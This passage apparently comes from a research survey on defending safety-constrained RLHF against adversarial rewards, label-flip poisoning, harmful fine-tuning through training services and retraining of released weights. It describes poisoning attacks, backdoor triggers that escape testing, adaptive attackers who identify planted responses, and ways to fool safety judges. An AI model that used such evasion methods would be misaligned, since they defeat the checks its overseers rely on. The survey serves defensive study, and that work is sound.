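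The result for full coverage would be the most useful for a cost model. In slides for the 2025 conference version, Mandal and colleagues attribute this result to a limit on the error in the learned weights. If the weights of a linear cost model were within a distance $\delta$ of the true ones, and no feature vector were longer than 1, the model's error on any response would be at most $\delta$. An adversarial reward couldn't lead the policy to responses with a larger error, so the defender could allow for the error by lowering the budget by $\delta$. But safety data are unlikely to cover every kind of dangerous response, and Mandal and colleagues leave more general reward models to future work.

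Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, take a different approach. They remove the $K$ comparisons whose flips would change the gradient most, whether or not anyone has flipped them, and train on the other $N-K$. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the $j$th-largest change that flipping one comparison could make. They prove that the gradient on the remaining data differs from the honest gradient by at most

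$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

The first fraction limits the bias from removing honest data, and the second limits the effect of flips that remain. For ordinary DPO, the limit is $\sum_{j=1}^K s_{(j)}/N$, because $K$ flips can't change the average gradient by more than that. The limit with the defence is therefore never smaller than the limit without it. The defence may still work better in practice, since removing the data may cause much less bias than the first fraction.

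Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the 160,000 training comparisons in a dataset of general human preferences and measured the resulting policy's KL distance from one trained on the honest labels. When the attack targeted the comparisons with the largest possible effect, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attack aimed at a particular policy, the distance was 0.118 with the best version of the defence and 0.130 with training that used the same extra penalty on changes to the weights but kept all the data. At smaller attack sizes, the defence could do more damage than the flips.

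Removing high-impact comparisons, which are between responses with very different features, could be a particular problem for a cost model because some of them may be the clearest examples of a harmful answer next to a safe one. The guarantee also fails if the defender sets $K$ below the true number of flips. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) likewise gives its learner an upper limit on the flips. A defender who can't rule out a corrupt annotation firm has no obvious way to choose that limit.

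*CompassDPO* (2026) reports tests on part of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with up to 30% of the comparisons randomly flipped. Every method got worse with more flips. Ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to them, while CompassDPO, which limits the influence of conflicting and extreme examples, did best at every flip rate. These results are evidence about careless labelling rather than attacks, since an attacker wouldn't flip labels at random. All four of these papers study a single preference signal, without a separate cost model.

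### Separate annotators

A defender can reduce the attacker's access by getting safety labels from people who have no connection to the helpfulness labels. In their 2025 paper on high-confidence safety constraints, Chittepu and colleagues used separate labels for helpfulness and harmfulness, but both sets came from one annotation project, as in Safe RLHF.

The best evidence for an independent source comes from *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), which flipped up to 40% of the preference labels and compared several training methods. The method that used an external reward model not trained on the flipped labels did best at every level. The experiment didn't include a constraint or a separate cost model. The analysis by Yang, Lyu and colleagues also supports asking several people to label each response, but only if the attacker can't influence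 most of them. The defender should therefore limit how many of a response's labels can come from the same firm.

### A trusted audit set

The two-worlds argument shows that the defender needs some labels that the attacker can't alter. A few trusted people can relabel a sample of the data, and the defender can compare their labels with the originals.

A random sample of labels is unlikely to reveal a concentrated attack. In the earlier example, the attacker altered 0.3% of the labels by reversing 60% of those for one kind of harm. Suppose honest labels disagree with the trusted ones 10% of the time. The attack raises the overall disagreement by only 0.24 percentage points, while sampling error in an audit of 1,000 labels is typically about 0.95 points. But if the defender checks 20 labels for that kind of harm, about 12 will disagree instead of the usual 2. The defender should therefore sample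 each kind of harm separately, and shouldn't rely on the untrusted annotators to sort responses into kinds. An attacker could still hide reversed labels in a narrower group than the audit covers.

Hidden tests can also discourage careless or dishonest work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a scheme that mixes tasks with known answers into annotators' ordinary work. The scheme fails if annotators can identify the test tasks perfectly before they start, because they can then work hard only on those. But it still beat the alternatives when annotators could partly guess which tasks were tests.

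Trusted labels can improve training as well as detect problems. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF using many noisy labels and a few clean ones, then uses that reward model to train a policy. On FFT, one of three safety tests, a version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.287 after training with an uncorrected reward model and about 0.515 with CleanRM. CleanRM scored about 16% higher than the next-best method. The experiments again used one reward signal, with no separate cost model.

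### Several cost models

A defender can train several cost models and use the highest cost any of them assigns to a response. An attacker could then exploit only harm that all of them miss. Suppose a second model catches 90% of the harm that the first one misses, reducing the reference model's share of missed harm from 0.1% to 0.01%. With $R/\beta = 5$, training would raise this share to about 1.5%, compared with 12.9% with one cost model. With $R/\beta = 10$, it would still reach 69%, so the defender also needs to limit the reward.

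The second model may catch far less than 90% if both models make the same mistakes, which is likely if they share a base model, training prompts or annotators. Taking the highest cost also makes the policy more cautious, because one model's false alarm is enough to penalise a harmless response. This measure has little experimental support. *SAFER* mentions methods that use several models to filter preference data, which differs from using several cost models to enforce a limit.

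### Retraining on the current policy's responses

A cost model learns from responses earlier policies produced, but an adversarial reward makes the current policy produce different ones. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* concludes that the cost model needs to recognise harm in the situations the current policy reaches. This supports collecting new labels during training, as Safe RLHF did between its three rounds.

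New labels are especially useful here because the attack makes missed harm more common. In the example, trusted annotators who check 1,000 responses should expect to find about one case of missed harm from the reference model, and about 129 after training with $R/\beta = 5$. The defender can add these cases to the cost model's training data, then resume policy training from an earlier checkpoint with the improved cost model. The reward may then push the policy towards other harm that the cost model misses, so one round of retraining may not be enough.

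The defender can use the tighter KL bound to help decide when to collect new labels. If trusted annotators find that 0.1% of the current policy's responses contain missed harm, a further KL distance of about 0.15 can raise this to at most 5%. The defender can pause at that point and check again. The bound covers all prompts together, so dangerous prompts need separate checks and a separate limit on the KL distance. The attacker must also be unable to influence the people who label the new responses, or each round of retraining gives the attacker another chance to train the cost model to treat harmful responses as safe.

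## Training services and released weights

A company that trains its own model can protect the cost, the multiplier and the weights. If it sells training as a service, customers supply the prompts and the reward, but the company still runs every update and can enforce a limit on harm. If it releases the weights, anyone can retrain the model without that limit, so the company can only try to make harmful retraining difficult before the release.

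### A cost that the customer cannot remove

Huang and colleagues, who proposed the Bait defence, measured how much damage a customer's reward can do when nothing restrains it. They used Tinker, a commercial training service from Thinking Machines Lab, to train the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with a reward that favoured harmful answers. A judge model scored its answers to three sets of harmful questions, with higher scores for more harmful answers. Training raised the average score from 5.34 to 53.00 on BeaverTails, which also supplied the training prompts, from 0.17 to 67.69 on AdvBench, and from 0.25 to 79.20 on HarmBench. Huang and colleagues say such an attack can cost as little as $20.

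A provider could add a cost without changing anything the customer does. The provider already has the prompts and responses, which are all a cost model needs, and the customer sends back only a score for each response. The provider can therefore compute its own cost $c$ for each response, normalise the reward $r$ and the cost separately, and train on $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ stays on the provider's servers, where the customer can't set it to zero. The reward doesn't affect which policies meet the cost budget, so an exact solution would stay within the budget whatever scores the customer sent.

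The customer still chooses the prompts, though, and innocent ones dilute the average cost. In the default attack that Huang and colleagues simulated, a fifth of the prompts were harmful, so a budget of 5% harmful answers overall would allow them on a quarter of the harmful prompts. To avoid depending on the customer's mix, the provider can add dangerous prompts of its own to every batch and keep the responses to itself. These responses have no customer reward, so the policy would be trained to raise

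$$r - \lambda_1 c \;\text{ on the customer's prompts}, \qquad -\lambda_2 c \;\text{ on the provider's prompts},$$

with the usual KL penalty on both. Each set of prompts has its own budget and its own multiplier.

The provider's prompts can reveal harm that spreads beyond the customer's topics, as it did on Tinker. But the provider must also limit the cost on the customer's prompts, or a customer could train a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the provider's prompts.

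Huang and colleagues did not test a cost of this kind. The argument for it rests on their account of who controls what, and on these assumptions:

- The cost model recognises the harm that the customer rewards.
- The provider scores everything the model does in a task. The innocent tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments allowed up to ten exchanges between the model and its environment, and a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result.
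- The provider controls the settings that affect the constraint. On Tinker, Huang and colleagues chose the learning rate and the length of the run themselves. A high learning rate lets the policy move further between updates of the multiplier, and a run that ends early may leave the multiplier too low.
- The provider keeps the weights and tests each model before the customer can use it.

### Testing the reward with planted responses

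A multiplier rises only after the policy exceeds its harm budget. Bait can detect a harmful reward earlier, because the provider supplies the harmful responses itself.

The provider first trains a separate model to answer harmful questions. During the customer's run, it repeats these steps:

1. The policy generates a group of responses to one of the customer's prompts. The experiments used groups of 24.
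2. The provider replaces some of them, 6 by default, with responses from the harmful model. It sends the mixture to the customer's reward function without saying which ones it planted.
3. It compares the mean rewards:

$$\delta = \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{planted}}) - \operatorname{mean}(r_{\text{policy}}).$$

4. If $\delta \ge 0$, it reverses the sign of every reward in the group. Otherwise it leaves the rewards alone.
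5. It updates the policy using only the policy's own responses.

Suppose the customer's reward gives the planted responses to a harmful question an average score of 8. The policy mostly refuses and scores 0, but one of its responses is partly harmful and scores 4. Since $\delta$ is positive, the provider reverses the rewards. The partly harmful response now has a reward of $-4$ and the refusals still have 0, so training makes refusals more likely.

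On an innocent task, the planted responses are another model's attempts at it. If the policy solves the task more often than the harmful model does, $\delta$ is negative and training continues as usual. Early in training, when the policy solved almost no tasks, Bait wrongly reversed the rewards in as many as 75% of the innocent groups. This did little damage because most of the rewards in those groups were 0, which reversal leaves unchanged.

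That explanation may not apply to every honest customer. All the innocent tasks in the experiments used a fixed rule that compared the result with the correct answer. A customer who rewards a certain writing style might give every response a different score, and the planted ones could score higher for reasons unrelated to harm. Bait would then train the policy to do the opposite of what the customer wanted. The published pseudocode also plants responses only in randomly chosen steps and leaves $\delta$ undefined in the others.

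### What Bait achieved

Tinker's customers can't change how it generates responses or updates the policy, so Huang and colleagues tested Bait on a system of their own. They mixed harmful questions with one of three innocent tasks: an arithmetic card game (EZPoints), a text simulation of household chores (AlfWorld), or a simulated online shop (WebShop). The figures are averages over three runs.

| Innocent task | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, Bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, Bait |
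|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints (default) | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In the default experiment, Bait kept the harm score almost unchanged from before training, at 6.75. The results on the other two tasks were less reliable because their harm scores varied between runs by 11.5 and 14.0 points. Some defended models may therefore have become considerably more harmful than the averages suggest. Accuracy hardly changed on either task.

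These models are small, with 3 billion parameters for the card game and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. Huang and colleagues also tried three models from the newer Qwen3-VL family on the card game. Without a defence, the harm score was 37.1 for the 2-billion-parameter model and 11.2 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Bait lowered these scores to 9.5 and 7.0. However, size alone does not reliably protect a model, given how harmful the 20-billion-parameter model became on Tinker, where all the training prompts were harmful.

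Bait raised total computation time by 3.8%, mostly because the harmful model had to generate its responses. Keeping that model loaded raised memory use per GPU by 46.7%, from 99.1 to 145.4 gigabytes.

The evaluation has two weaknesses. Huang and colleagues compared Bait only with having no defence, so it is unclear whether a provider would do better with a cost model. They also used the same judge, Qwen3-8B, to supply the harmful reward and evaluate the trained models. A policy trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever that judge considers harmful, so the evaluation may exaggerate the harm without a defence and therefore the benefit of Bait. Both figures will also miss any kind of harm the judge overlooks. They were more careful with the provider's side, training the harmful model with a different judge and different questions from the attacker's.

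### A customer who knows about Bait

The customer controls every score, so a customer who knows about Bait can try to guess which responses the provider planted and give them low scores. In the most successful version of this attack that Huang and colleagues tried, Bait missed about 30% of the groups with a harmful reward, compared with about 5% when the attacker did not adapt.

The final models were no more harmful, though. With six planted responses, the harm score was 6.2 against the adaptive attacker and 6.9 against the original one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's wrong guesses, which lower the scores of harmful responses that came from the policy and so disrupt the harmful training. Even with no planted responses, the altered reward produced a harm score of 18.9, compared with 28.6 for the original reward. It probably also helps that when Bait misses 30% of the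 groups, it still reverses the rewards in the other 70%, so more than two groups discourage harm for every one that encourages it.

Planting a single response is riskier than planting six. It worked equally well against the original attack, with a harm score of 6.1, but the adaptive attacker raised the score to 13.7.

A customer who could reliably identify the planted responses would defeat the test. The provider should therefore make them resemble the policy's responses in length and style, which may be difficult because they come from a different model. Bait also works only if the planted responses are more harmful than the policy's. If the two are equally harmful, the expected difference is zero and the test is close to a coin toss.

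Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that Bait misses a harmful reward. Let $h$ be the expected difference between the mean rewards, as a fraction of the reward's full range, and let $n$ be the number of planted responses or the number of policy responses, whichever is smaller. The chance of a miss is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,h^2\right).$$

With 6 planted responses out of 24 and $h = 0.6$, the theorem's upper limit on Bait's miss rate is about 0.68, or roughly two thirds of the harmful groups. Even if $h$ were 1, its maximum, the limit would be about 0.10. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% when $h = 0.6$, the provider would need at least 21 planted responses and 21 from the policy. The measured miss rate was far below the limit, so the evidence for Bait comes from the experiments and not from the theorem.

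A provider could also use the test to decide whether to stop a run. If Bait misses 30% of harmful groups and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten in a row is about six in a million. The provider would have to ignore groups in which all the policy's rewards are equal, or it would stop many honest runs early. Bait gives early warning about the reward, but it can't enforce a budget because it doesn't measure how harmful the policy is. The provider could therefore combine it with a cost and a multiplier.

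### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who downloads the weights can delete the cost term, so the developer can influence the result only through the model the attacker starts from. In theory this offers little protection. If the developer reduces the share of harmful responses from 1% to one in a million, the attacker can cancel the reduction in the optimal KL-penalised policy by raising the reward for harm by $9.2\beta$, and the attacker sets both the reward and $\beta$.

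Real training is harder for the attacker than the theory implies, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses that the policy generates. If one response in a million is harmful, a run that generates 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of producing at least one. The algorithm also needs differences in reward, so the policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score.

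Most earlier defences for released weights were designed to resist supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker supplies the harmful answers. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that harmful reinforcement learning does more damage. After this kind of attack, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of dangerous requests, compared with 68.1% for the most harmful version they produced by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also left the model's accuracy on school maths problems almost unchanged, at 89.2% compared with 89.4% originally, while the supervised fine-tuned version scored 49.4%. This matters because an attacker who wants help with a complicated task needs a capable model.

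### Refusals that leave little to reward

Under attack, a model usually becomes harmful gradually. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) gives an example. The model at first refused with a polite explanation. After ten training steps it refused but added some general tips, and after twenty it gave harmful instructions. A refusal with tips is slightly more useful than one without, so a harmful reward can favour it and then move the policy further toward harmful answers.

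Cao's defence, Reward Neutralization, tries to remove those intermediate responses. Before release, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model to refuse harmful requests, giving the highest reward to short, uninformative refusals and less to those that include explanations or technical details. If the model's responses to these requests all become equally uninformative, training with a harmful reward should have no differences to amplify. Cao trained each category of harm separately, using 60 to 80 prompts for each.

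Cao tested this on three models and two categories, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with 20 new prompts in each. The table shows how harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed during the attack.

| Model | Defence | Before the attack | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | None | 0.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| | Reward Neutralization | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
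| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 7.9 |
| | Reward Neutralization | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | None | 0.3 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| | Reward Neutralization | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defended models stayed at or below 2 throughout. But Cao's claim that ordinary models collapse within 50 steps does not fit Qwen2.5-7B, which had reached only 2.5 at that point and took much longer to become very harmful. The defended version of the same model was still getting worse, from 0.1 at step 50 to 2.0 at step 200, so a longer attack might have made it more harmful.

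Cao argues that the defence works whatever the attacker's reward is. This can't be true in general, because a reward function can distinguish between any two responses that differ, including two short refusals. The defence makes the differences that are useful to an attacker rarer and harder to find. Cao did not test it against an attacker who knew about it and adapted.

The experiments have other limitations. Cao scored harm by the same criteria as the attacker's reward, a drawback shared with the tests of Bait, which used one judge for both. Cao also didn't measure how well the defended models handled ordinary tasks. One printed response from a defended model after the attack is a short, meaningless phrase, so some of the low harm scores may come from models that had stopped producing sensible language. Such models would be of no use to the attacker, but the method aims to keep refusals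 intact. Cao trained each category separately, so a developer would have to anticipate every category that an attacker might choose.

### Removing the variety from responses to harmful requests

Token Buncher, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, works on the variety of the model's responses directly. It measures variety by entropy. If the probabilities of the possible next tokens are $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, the entropy is

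$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain, and about 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability one half. If the entropy is close to zero at every step, the model gives almost the same response every time, so there are almost no differences between responses for the attacker to reward.

Feng and colleagues prove a version of this. The gradient that the attacker can use satisfies

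$$\|\nabla J\| \le L\,(R_{\max} + \beta\kappa)\,\sqrt{\bar H},$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $L$ and $\kappa$ are constants that limit how sensitive the network is and how far the policy has moved from the attacker's reference model. As the entropy approaches zero, so does the gradient. At any entropy above zero, though, a larger reward allows a larger gradient. If the attacker multiplies the reward by 100 and it dominates the bracket, the entropy must be 10,000 times lower to give the same limit. The theorem also covers only the early part of an attack, while $\kappa$ is small. And a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small change in the weights, because optimisers such as AdamW, which Feng and colleagues used in their attacks, rescale each update.

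The first attempt trained the model to lower its entropy on harmful prompts. After an attack, the share of harmful responses to StrongREJECT fell only from 78.6% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. The low entropy had not carried over to all of the attacker's prompts, and the few varied responses that remained were enough for the attacker's training to reinforce.

Token Buncher therefore uses reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model generates several responses to each harmful prompt and gets a higher reward for those with lower entropy, so training also covers unusual responses that a fixed dataset would miss. On ordinary prompts, the reward instead penalises departures from the original model.

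The entropy reward does not measure harm. If a model's most likely response to a prompt is harmful, lowering the entropy could make that response even more likely. In practice, the starting models refused most harmful requests, and Token Buncher reduced their rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT to zero before any attack. The risk is still a reason to finish constrained training before preparing the model for release. Feng and colleagues also recommend applying the defence after training on human feedback.

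The second part of the method, the Token Noiser, is designed for attacks that partly succeed. At each position in a refusal, it trains the model to give the expected token a probability of 99% and to spread the remaining 1% randomly over all the others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each of the others gets about one chance in ten million. The tokens that would begin a harmful answer may have been the most likely alternatives to a refusal, but after this training they no longer stand out from thousands of random ones. If an attacker's training then makes the refusal less likely, the probability tends to shift to tokens that produce nonsense.

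Feng and colleagues attacked three models with four reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT. For attacked models, it shows the range across the four algorithms. The other defences, RepNoise, CTRAP, Booster and SEAM, were all designed to resist supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Before the attack, no defence | After, no defence | After, four other defences | After, Token Buncher |
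|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.3% | 68–79% | 57–84% | 0–1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 70–80% | 46–85% | 0–1.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.1% | 81–86% | 71–86% | 0–1.9% |

The evidence for Token Buncher is stronger than the evidence for Bait or Reward Neutralization. One model supplied the attacker's reward, and two others judged the results. Feng and colleagues chose the main judge after comparing candidates with human labels for 480 responses. They also tested whether the attacked models could answer specialist questions placed in a harmful context. Without a defence, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these questions rose from 15% to between 63% and 65% after the attack. With Token Buncher, its accuracy was 8% before the attack and between 4% and 8% after it.

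Ordinary users would notice little difference in a defended model. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school maths fell from 89.4% to 87.6%, and its compliance with safe requests that resemble dangerous ones fell from 98.4% to 96.0%. Developers could still fine-tune a defended model for harmless tasks without removing the protection. After such fine-tuning, an attack on Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful responses to less than 1% of prompts.

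### Attackers who change their method

Feng and colleagues also tested Token Buncher against attackers who knew how it worked. On Qwen2.5-7B, more random sampling by the attacker raised harmful responses to at most 3.1% on StrongREJECT, and increasing the randomness further produced garbled text. An attacker who rewarded high entropy as well as harm reached 1.6%, because raising the entropy also amplified the noise. Training for 500 steps instead of 200 made no difference.

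Prompts very different from the defender's raised the share to 14.1%. Feng and colleagues then added a tenth of those prompts to the defence's training, which brought the share back to zero. This shows that a developer can close a gap after finding it, though if the weights are already released, only the next version can include the fix.

Supervised fine-tuning is a more basic problem for both defences. The entropy bound concerns learning from the policy's own responses. An attacker who supplies harmful answers doesn't need the policy to generate any, and the training signal is stronger when the model assigns those answers a low probability. Feng and colleagues tested an attacker who began with supervised fine-tuning and then switched to reinforcement learning. The model became more harmful but lost much of its ability in maths. Adding SEAM, which is meant to make a model deteriorate when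 someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, reduced that ability further. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker willing to accept a less capable model can still make it produce harmful text.

How much this trade-off protects people depends on how long it lasts. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) tested six defences against supervised fine-tuning on four open-weight models at three learning rates. It continued the same attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended up almost as harmful as an undefended one. However, one defence kept harm low on one model throughout, and in several runs the attacker recovered harmful behaviour only by damaging the model's general ability.

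The six defences did not include Reward Neutralization or Token Buncher, and none of the attacks used reinforcement learning. But Zloczower and colleagues point out that a developer who releases weights must always choose the defence first, while the attacker can examine the model and then decide how long to train. Cao limited tests to 200 steps, and Feng and colleagues limited theirs to 500, but an attacker can train for longer. A training service that has kept the weights can stop a run, lower the budget or correct its cost model when it discovers a new attack.

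## Testing whether the constraint holds before release

Before releasing a model or giving a customer access to it, the defender needs evidence that the finished model meets the limit on harm. A training log that shows the cost within budget is not enough. The log covers only the training prompts, some of which the attacker may have chosen. The costs come from the same cost model that the policy learned to satisfy, so harm that the cost model misses is recorded as safe. The logged average also covers many updates, each with a slightly different policy. Suppose the log averages the last 100 updates, and the policy gave harmful answers 4% of the time in the first 90 and 14% in the last 10. The log shows 5%, but the finished model gives harmful answers 14% of the time.

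### A procedure that can return no model

In their 2025 paper, Chittepu and colleagues add a release test to constrained training. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), is a Seldonian algorithm, a type of algorithm that *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes. The user chooses a limit $\tau$ on the average cost and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of getting a model that exceeds it. The procedure has four steps:

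1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy on the training set with a pessimistic estimate of the cost. If $\bar c$ is the measured average and $s$ the standard deviation, the constraint is $\bar c + K s \le \tau$.
3. Generate responses to the $m$ test prompts, score them with the cost model, and calculate an upper limit on the true average:

$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

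where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution.

4. If $U \le \tau$, return the model. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Step 2 is pessimistic because a policy trained for low cost on one set of prompts tends to look safer on those prompts than it is. With $\delta = 0.1$, batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, $K$ is about 0.5, so the training target is an average cost half a standard deviation below the limit.

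Training is therefore stricter than the release test. In the earlier example, 90% of responses have a cost of $-2$ and 10% have a cost of $+10$, so the average is $-0.8$ and the standard deviation is 3.6. With $K = 0.5$, the pessimistic estimate is $+1.0$, which exceeds a limit of 0. But with 4,000 test prompts, the upper limit $U$ is about $-0.73$, so the release test would accept this model even though one response in ten is seriously harmful.

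Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns a model over the limit with probability at most $\delta$. The proof makes no assumption about how the policy was trained, so an adversarial reward can't weaken the guarantee if the attacker can't influence the test prompts or the cost model.

But, as with repeated tests of saved checkpoints, a customer who keeps submitting models that exceed the limit may eventually have one pass by luck. The defender can prevent this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of attempts, as long as the customer learns only that the earlier models failed. For ten attempts, this makes the test's margin about 1.8 times as wide.

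A failed test also doesn't repair the policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a policy someone else has already trained. Chittepu and colleagues count "No Solution Found" as safe by definition and suggest that the developer might go back to the base model, but doing so is safe only if the base model is safe.

### What the experiments and the guarantee cover

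Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\delta = 0.1$, a limit of 0 and resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts. Every model passed its test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the 10% that $\delta$ allows. However, none of the models was unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test rejects unsafe models.

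They also tried stricter limits on Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 test prompts and one run per limit. Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, $-4$ and $-7$, but only HC-RLHF met $-9$ and $-12$. Support was more modest when GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. Nobody tampered with the reward in any of these experiments.

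The guarantee covers only the average output of the training cost model. If that model misses a kind of harm, the test will miss it too, however many prompts it uses. It's also unclear what a limit of 0 means. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe/unsafe labels that give Safe RLHF's costs a zero point, so adding an arbitrary constant to every cost could turn a pass into a failure.

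The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, because users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and rare harmful prompts may become common. If the customer supplied the dataset, splitting it into training and test sets doesn't help, because the test prompts come from the attacker too.

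Finally, the t-test relies on the average being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's responses is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the rest have a cost of 0. A test with 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of finding no harmful responses. The measured average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the upper limit is zero too.

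### How many prompts a test needs

An exact calculation avoids this problem when the judge gives a yes-or-no answer. If a model gives harmful responses at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model gives no harmful responses to 1,000 prompts, the upper confidence limit on its probability of harmful output is about 0.3%. This is a simple case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to this probability.

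For costs that can take any value between 0 and 1, the defender can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative to the t-test. At 95% confidence, the true average is at most the measured average plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}},$$

which is 0.039 for 1,000 prompts. The table compares the two methods. Its last two columns show how many harmful responses a model can give and still pass a test for a true rate of at most 5%.

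| Independent prompts | Upper limit if none are harmful | Hoeffding margin | Harmful responses allowed, exact | Harmful responses allowed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.122 | 1 | Can't pass |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.071 | 8 | Can't pass |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.039 | 38 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.012 | 463 | 377 |

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to certify failure rates, but warns that this method can greatly overestimate the true rate and lead developers to retrain or abandon safe models. For yes-or-no judgements, the exact binomial calculation is better.

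Both methods require independent prompts. If a set of 1,000 prompts consists of 50 requests, each phrased in 20 ways, and the model responds similarly to every phrasing of a request, the set provides little more evidence than 50 prompts. With no harmful responses to 50 prompts, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses is 5.8%.

### Why a secret trigger can escape the test

These limits apply to prompts like those in the test. If the model has a backdoor with a secret trigger, the test prompts almost certainly won't contain that trigger.

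In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied malicious annotators who planted a trigger through preference data. Rando and Tramèr used ordinary RLHF with no separate cost constraint. Poisoning 0.5% of the data lowered the reward model's accuracy in identifying the safer response from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed about the same even when 10% of the data was poisoned, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. Getting the backdoor into the final policy was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data for models with up to 13 billion parameters.

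A defender can search for the trigger, but the search may fail. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models in *ToxScreen* to test search methods. Their best method tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on around 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. But a defender in practice has no list that is sure to contain the trigger. Even for a trigger of two tokens, there are 576 million ordered pairs of 24,000 tokens. Gradient-based searches never found the trigger. One type of backdoor had no trigger word and became active whenever the prompt concerned a particular person.

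Microsoft announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%.

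The scanner relies on the model repeating poisoned training data it has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea by generating 512 unprompted samples from another backdoored model. Only one sample was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated the backdoor.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender can, in theory, recover a trigger that an attacker planted only through poisoned labels, including preference labels. The defender needs as many labelled examples of prompts with and without the trigger as the attacker used, and can then repeat the attacker's training to learn the rule. Access to the model's weights doesn't provide those examples. If the attacker controls more than the labels, the backdoor may be undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in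 Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives constructions that no efficient test can detect, even with a full description of the trained model.

A training service that stores every prompt and score the customer sends may already have some of the examples. It can run the finished model on all those prompts and check each response separately. This replay will include the trigger if it appeared in the training prompts. But it could miss a backdoor that was already in the reference model, and an outside auditor who has only the weights can't run the replay.

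### A test plan

Testing should start with the judge, because every later result depends on it. The judge should have a different base model from the training cost model and be trained on labels from different annotators. The defender shouldn't use it during training or to choose checkpoints. Even then, attacks can fool it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a study in which some attacks could make judges classify every harmful output as safe. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) offers a way to check for this by testing safety judges on the same examples after changes to the style or the output.

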